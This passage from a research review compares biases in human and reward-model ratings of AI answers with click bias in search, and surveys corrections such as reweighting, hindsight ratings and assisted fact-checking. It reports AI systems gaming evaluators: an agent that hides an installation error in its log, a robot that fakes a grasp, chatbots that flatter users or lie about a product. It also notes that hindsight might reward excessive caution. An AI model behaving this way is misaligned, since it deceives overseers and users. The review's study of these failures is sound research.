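The model relied much less on appearance but became no better at recognising correct answers, since its accuracy didn't improve on pairs with matching styles. Whether the change improves accuracy on the other pairs depends on how often the wrong answer has the richer style. If the correct answer has the richer style in 60% of the pairs that differ in style, accuracy on those pairs falls from 69.5% to 66.8%.

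For a reward model used in training, it may still be worth losing some average accuracy to remove an error that training would amplify. A small average error does little harm when a reward model ranks answers that already exist. But training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, so if polished wrong answers get high scores, the trained model will write more of them.

The new weights also unexpectedly made the model worse at preferring helpful answers to refusals. On harmless requests where the helpful answer was also the more detailed or formatted one, its accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The training data included 2,112 pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, and the method gave many of these pairs less weight, probably in part because the preferred answer was longer. Restoring their normal weight removed about two thirds of the drop. A more detailed set of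 targets nearly eliminated the drop, but lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points instead of 1.4.

The calculated weight was negative for 5.3% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues trained the model on these pairs as if the rejected answer had won. Estimating the weights took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, not counting the retraining. The same weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma models, but had much less effect on a Llama model.

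A method called SteerRM needs no training and suppresses internal features linked to formatting while the reward model runs. Wang and colleagues report that SteerRM's main version improved accuracy on the misleading pairs by up to 10.3 points, compared with 14.2 for their own method.

### When raters see only part of what happened

Adjusting length or formatting doesn't help when the rater can't see what went wrong. OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which was closer to the goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position.

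Depth is hard to judge in a flat image, so the evaluator wasn't necessarily careless. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see, without changing the learning method.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a theory of such cases. An evaluator sees some of what an AI system did, guesses the rest, and prefers whatever seems better on that basis. Let *J* be the average true value of a system's behaviour and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value it appears to have. Then

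$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

where $E^+$ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the behaviour and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it.

Suppose training produces behaviour that looks best but isn't. Its *J* is lower than that of the best behaviour, but its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher, so overestimation ($E^+$) must have risen, underestimation ($E^-$) must have fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call behaviour *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and increases overestimation, and *overjustification* if it reduces underestimation while lowering true value. Neither definition requires intent on the system's part.

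In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install a second program, CUDA. The evaluator reads only a log. If the CUDA installation fails, the agent can leave the error in the log or use a command that hides it. A log with a hidden error looks the same as one from an agent that installed the driver and stopped. The table gives values for an evaluator who, on seeing such a log, thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure.

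| What happened | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Both programs installed | 11 | 11 |
| Driver installed, CUDA not attempted | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

Hiding the error lowers the outcome's true value by 1 point but raises its apparent value by 2. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, honest attempts are worth 3.5 on average and attempts that hide errors are worth 3.0. The evaluator rates them 3.5 and 4.5, so training favours hiding errors. With these values, showing the error earns a higher rating only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a log with no error message means the installation failed.

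Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. But to this evaluator, stopping appears to be worth −4.4, while an attempt with full logging appears to be worth −2.5, its true value. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail and whose only advantage is to show that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting justifying last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. A model that pads an answer to show how hard it worked could be doing something similar.

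A reward model could in principle correct for what the evaluator didn't see. Lang and colleagues gave the learning software the exact beliefs a simulated evaluator would form from each log. This produced the best behaviour in three of the four test cases where ordinary training had gone wrong. It failed in the example in the table because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so the evaluator's choices can't show how they value each of these outcomes. Real evaluators' beliefs are also much harder to specify than those in a toy example with seven states.

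### Is it worse to train on ratings than to compete for clicks?

Search has a similar problem, because page owners write titles and text to attract clicks. *Extractive Explanations for Interpretable Text Ranking* (2021) points out that a search engine that learns from clicks can promote a page with an enticing title and little relevant content. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) describes experiments in which less successful publishers copied the top-ranked ones, which made the documents more alike.

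Training against a reward model applies more direct pressure than search ranking does. A page owner tries a new title, waits for the ranking to change and usually has to guess why it did. A model in training gets a score for every answer, and the training software adjusts the model based on that score. The 2017 project also trained a robot to do a backflip. A person judged about 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the reward model scored the rest of the roughly 70 hours of simulated practice.

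Another difference is that people can learn from being misled. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (2018) reports that clickbait on social media measurably increases visits to pages but loses its effect as people recognise it and opt out. A trick that earns a high score from a reward model will keep earning it unless the developers collect new ratings, as the 2017 project did throughout training.

Developers can also reduce the pressure more easily than search companies. They can stop training early, keep the model closer to its starting point, or use automatic tests where answers can be checked. A search company can change its ranking formula, but it can't stop page owners from adapting to the new one. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) treats the choice of formula as part of the problem, because the formula affects what publishers have an incentive to write.

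Stronger pressure isn't always harmful either, because it amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, which can include accuracy. For each of a set of questions in which the user had expressed a false belief, Shapira and colleagues compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The answers that agreed scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

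Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user who is wrong, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This requires software that reliably detects agreement, even when it is only implied, and a model in training could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. They also suspect, but haven't tested, that ratings from the person who wrote the question produce more sycophantic models, because that person may believe the mistake in the question. If they are right, arena votes, which come from the people who asked the questions, would be riskier training data than ratings from independent annotators.

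The pressure on a model is probably stronger than the pressure on a page owner, at least while training continues without fresh ratings. The experiment in which raters approved more wrong answers after training shows that the effect can be large. But nobody seems to have measured the two pressures on the same scale, and the one on a model could turn out not to be stronger if the developer stops training early or checks answers automatically.

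## Which corrections used for clicks also work for ratings?

Search companies can adjust their click data, design captions that mislead less, watch what people do after a click, or pay assessors to read the pages. Each has a counterpart for ratings of AI outputs, though some carry over much better than others.

### Adjusting the data

To correct clicks for position, researchers compare clicks on the same result at different ranks. Suppose people click on a result 30% of the time in first place and 12% of the time in fourth. If $e_k$ is the probability that somebody looks at rank *k*, and *a* is how attractive the result is, then

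$$\frac{P(\text{click at rank 4})}{P(\text{click at rank 1})} = \frac{e_4 \times a}{e_1 \times a} = \frac{e_4}{e_1} = \frac{0.12}{0.30} = 0.4$$

The page's attractiveness cancels out, so fourth place gets 40% as much attention as first, whatever the page is like. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, changed the ranking of a major search engine to collect data of this kind, then used it to compare four explanations of position bias. Search engines can also vary captions, as Google did with bold text.

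Rating data rarely allow this. Suppose a rating *R* is the sum of what the content deserves, *Q*, and an undeserved bonus *w* for each unit of some surface feature *s*. The difference between two answers is then

$$R_1 - R_2 = (Q_1 - Q_2) + w\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

If the answers had the same content in two styles, *Q* would cancel out and *w* would be easy to estimate. But two models nearly always write different content, and the answer with more headings or citations may actually be better. Style control therefore estimates *w* plus whatever quality tends to accompany the feature. Statisticians call this an *identification problem*. More votes would make the estimate of that total more precise but wouldn't separate its two parts.

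An experiment can solve this problem. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut ChatGPT's answers to three sentences and added zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations from a real search for the answer's text, while others got links from other people's questions.

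Citations raised participants' trust in answers, even when the citations were random. A random link can't support the answer, so the trust it adds is undeserved. Participants did trust answers with random citations less than answers with real ones, so they noticed the difference to some extent. Five citations raised trust no more than one did, which suggests that the relationship between the number of citations and votes in Search Arena may partly reflect something else, such as how much research the model had done. But people in Search Arena compared two longer answers, and extra citations could have a different effect there.

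The statistical test also seems to treat about 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person saw only one number of citations. The results are therefore less certain than the reported significance suggests. Still, an arena could use this kind of data to decide how much of a style effect to remove.

### Changing what people see

Search engines can also try to choose snippets that make more relevant pages look more relevant. He, Duboue and Nie (2012), in *Bridging the Gap between Intrinsic and Perceived Relevance in Snippet Generation*, trained software to do this using pairs of pages that assessors had graded for the same query. Whenever the less relevant page had the snippet that matched the query better, training favoured closer-matching sentences from the more relevant page and weaker-matching ones from the less relevant page.

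For the query "discovery channel store", one page was about a company's rebranding work. A commercial search engine's snippet for the page began with the words "Discovery Channel Stores", and assessors thought the page looked relevant. The new software's snippet was a sentence about profit margins, and assessors correctly judged that the page wasn't relevant.

He and colleagues tested the software on 754 pages for 47 queries. They compared it with the commercial search engine and with an ordinary program for summarising a page in light of a query. Their results work out as follows for every 100 pages, of which about 31 were relevant:

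| | Search engine | Ordinary summariser | New software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant pages that looked relevant | 19 | 17 | 18 |
| Irrelevant pages that looked relevant | 26 | 16 | 16 |

The new snippets removed about ten misleading captions per 100 pages and lost almost no relevant pages, but the ordinary summariser removed just as many misleading captions. The new training method itself made another one or two relevant pages per 100 look relevant, which is fewer than 15 pages in the whole test.

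One of the software's inputs was how well the whole page matched the query, so its snippets partly reflect the search engine's own estimate of the page's relevance. This helps searchers, but a search engine that learns from their clicks is then partly learning from its own estimates. The problem is worse for ratings, because developers can't make the better answer look better without knowing which one it is, and they collect ratings to find that out.

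Arenas therefore mostly try to make answers look alike. SciArena, for example, strips out formatting. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming arena that shows both answers only when both are ready, so that voters can't reward the faster model. Removing a cue avoids the identification problem, because nobody has to estimate how much weight voters gave it. But a model then gets no credit for a layout that helps the reader. Length is harder to equalise, because shortening an answer changes what it says.

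An arena can also show voters more of what matters. BigCodeArena runs each program and lets voters try the resulting web page or game before they choose. Zhuo and colleagues tested whether this helps AI judges by asking 15 models to predict people's votes with and without the results of running the code. Thirteen did better with the results, including GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 54.6% to 63.8%. Two did worse, and the accuracy of one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

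The voters had also seen the programs run, so some of the improvement may come from giving the judges the same information the voters had. The improvement doesn't show that running a program makes people's votes more accurate, although that seems very likely for programs that crash. A running program also has surface features. For example, an attractive web page may store passwords insecurely, and a voter who clicks around in it won't notice.

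### Judging after use

The usual way to correct clicks for misleading captions is to look at what searchers do after clicking. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, explain why the common rule of counting only visits of at least 30 seconds is too crude. One person searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" and spent 55 seconds on a difficult page that assessors judged unsatisfactory. Another wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm and found an answer in 19 seconds.

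Kim and colleagues instead estimated how long satisfied and dissatisfied searchers stay on a page, depending on features such as its topic, length and reading difficulty. They needed far more examples than assessors could label, so they used 104,000 clicks and treated each as unsatisfying if the searcher then reworded the query. Their model predicted assessors' judgments significantly better than models that used dwell time without these adjustments.

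*Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* reports that satisfied searchers behave differently from one another, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predict satisfaction better than a single model for everyone. *Evaluating Implicit Measures to Improve Web Search* found that the best predictions of satisfaction with individual pages combined clicks, time on the results page and how the person left the page or ended the search.

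Reading time would be a poor correction for ratings of AI answers, because padding makes people read for longer. Reworded questions are more promising, since a user who asks the same thing again probably didn't get what they wanted. But neither reveals a false answer that the user believes. To detect one, somebody has to find out what happened when the user relied on it.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to build this into training. Their chatbot advises shoppers who want a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot can see which products have it. Buying a product without the feature scores −1, buying nothing scores 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

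Suppose no television in the shop has 8K resolution, but the chatbot says that one does, and the shopper is 90% sure it is telling the truth. If it would be the cheapest suitable product, the purchase seems to be worth

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.8$$

so the shopper gives the chatbot a good rating. An honest chatbot would have sent the shopper away with nothing, worth 0. Ratings at the end of the chat therefore favour the lie. Once the shopper has the television at home, it is worth −1, and honesty wins.

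Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the outcome before the rating. The simulation doesn't need the chatbot's statements as input, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. They trained one version of a small Llama model on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after the simulated outcome. Then 200 people used one of the two versions in a simulated shop. They rated that version after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their needs.

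| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings are almost identical. An arena that collected votes at the end of each chat would have ranked the two chatbots as equal, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is clear evidence that similar apparent quality can hide a large difference in actual quality.

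The experiment has two important limits. The ratings used in training came from a larger Llama model playing the customer, so only the final test involved people. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so they would not have penalized a chatbot for wrongly telling them that no product was suitable. Hindsight of this kind could therefore reward excessive caution. More generally, a simulator can't reveal consequences it has no information about, such as the side effects of an unfamiliar drug.

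Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected delayed ratings from people using chatbots in everyday life. Their browser extension prompted eight people to rate a conversation when it ended, and again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. They got both ratings for 71 conversations. Trust changed in 40 of these, falling in 32 and rising in 8. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on ChatGPT's answer, then learned that the policy had been repealed.

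The direction is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Of the five reported qualities, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), which could easily be chance. Ratings that start near the top of a scale also have more room to fall than to rise. One participant said the repeated questions had made them more critical.

Some ratings would change over time even if raters never used the answer. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their choices after three days, their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested models only on strong ones. A study of delayed ratings therefore needs a comparison group that rates the answer again without having used it.

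Hindsight also helps only if people discover the mistake. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions more often than average. They approved much less often than average when they showed signs of having acted on the AI's words against their own judgment, often with regret. But they approved more often than average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them.

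### Helping raters check

Search companies avoid much of this trouble by paying assessors to read the page. For an AI answer, reading isn't enough, and people seldom do more unless they have to. Participants in the citation experiment checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, although they could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it. They had less trust in the answers they checked. That may be because checking exposed problems or, as Ding and colleagues expected, because people check what they already doubt.

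Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, ran a trial of assisted checking at Google DeepMind. Raters recruited online judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, and the researchers compared these verdicts with labels from high-quality raters. Unaided individuals were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker that could search the web.

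The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' majority verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

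Jain and colleagues then gave raters different parts of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. None of the other eight kinds of help made a significant difference overall. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did much better where the AI was right and significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, despite warnings that it could be mistaken. Showing them two opposing arguments avoided this harm but didn't help.

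Even the benefit of the quotations is uncertain. Nine kinds of help were tested, so one result with p = 0.023 could be chance. In a later round, the quotations made no significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. Jain and colleagues think the raters no longer needed the help, since unaided accuracy over all the sentences had risen to 82.7%, but the first benefit may have been partly luck.

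Raters in the later round also worked more slowly, at about 13 sentences an hour compared with 25 in the first round, so some of their improvement may come from taking more time. At 13 sentences an hour, checking a 20-sentence answer takes about an hour and a half, and checking a pair takes about three hours. Checking only the sentences on which the AI is unsure, about 15% in this trial, takes roughly 15 minutes per answer.

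AI-written critiques have a similar weakness to AI verdicts. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) had GPT-4o write arguments for and against possible answers to common-sense questions. People's average plausibility rating changed in 42% to 71% of cases, depending on the questions and the arguments shown. A model that can argue either side on request can sway a rater without giving evidence of which side is right. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) adds that even a detailed, wide-ranging AI critique can influence which problems the human reviewer looks at.

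*EduPanel* (2026) uses a design that could measure both the help and the harm. Twelve experts scored teaching videos on their own, then again after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had secretly altered up to three of the AI's ten scores for each video, so they could distinguish experts who checked the AI's work from experts who copied it. The same design would work for ratings of AI answers, with factual errors planted in the critique.

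Giving raters detailed criteria takes less work than having them check facts, but asking crowdworkers to score accuracy separately didn't make them notice planted errors. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose. In its experiments, annotators didn't notice when researchers had swapped their recorded preferences, which casts doubt on explanations that raters give afterwards. Stating criteria first may make choices more consistent, but raters still have to check facts to judge accuracy.

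Using expert raters has better support, since experts penalised major errors and unsupported citations more than other raters did. But expertise isn't enough when experts hurry, as the lawyers who favoured longer answers show.

### Combining a few checks with many quick ratings

Search companies don't have to choose between clicks and assessors. Chapelle and Zhang got their best ranking function by training on both. Developers could likewise collect many quick ratings, have raters check a random sample of the answers thoroughly, and use the difference to correct the rest:

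$$\text{corrected average} = \text{average quick rating} + \text{average change after checking}$$

Suppose model A's quick ratings average 74 and model B's average 70. In a random sample of 200 answers from each, checking lowers A's ratings by an average of 6 points and B's by 1. The corrected averages are 68 and 69, so A no longer leads. If the changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error for the corrected difference is about 3 points, too large to say that B is better. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 1,700 checked answers per model. At 15 minutes an answer, that is more than 400 hours of work for each model.

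The checked sample could also help with the identification problem. If checking lowers ratings more for long answers than for short ones, the difference estimates how much of the bonus for length was undeserved. Developers could then remove only that part. The sample has to be random, because people who choose what to check will pick the answers they already distrust.
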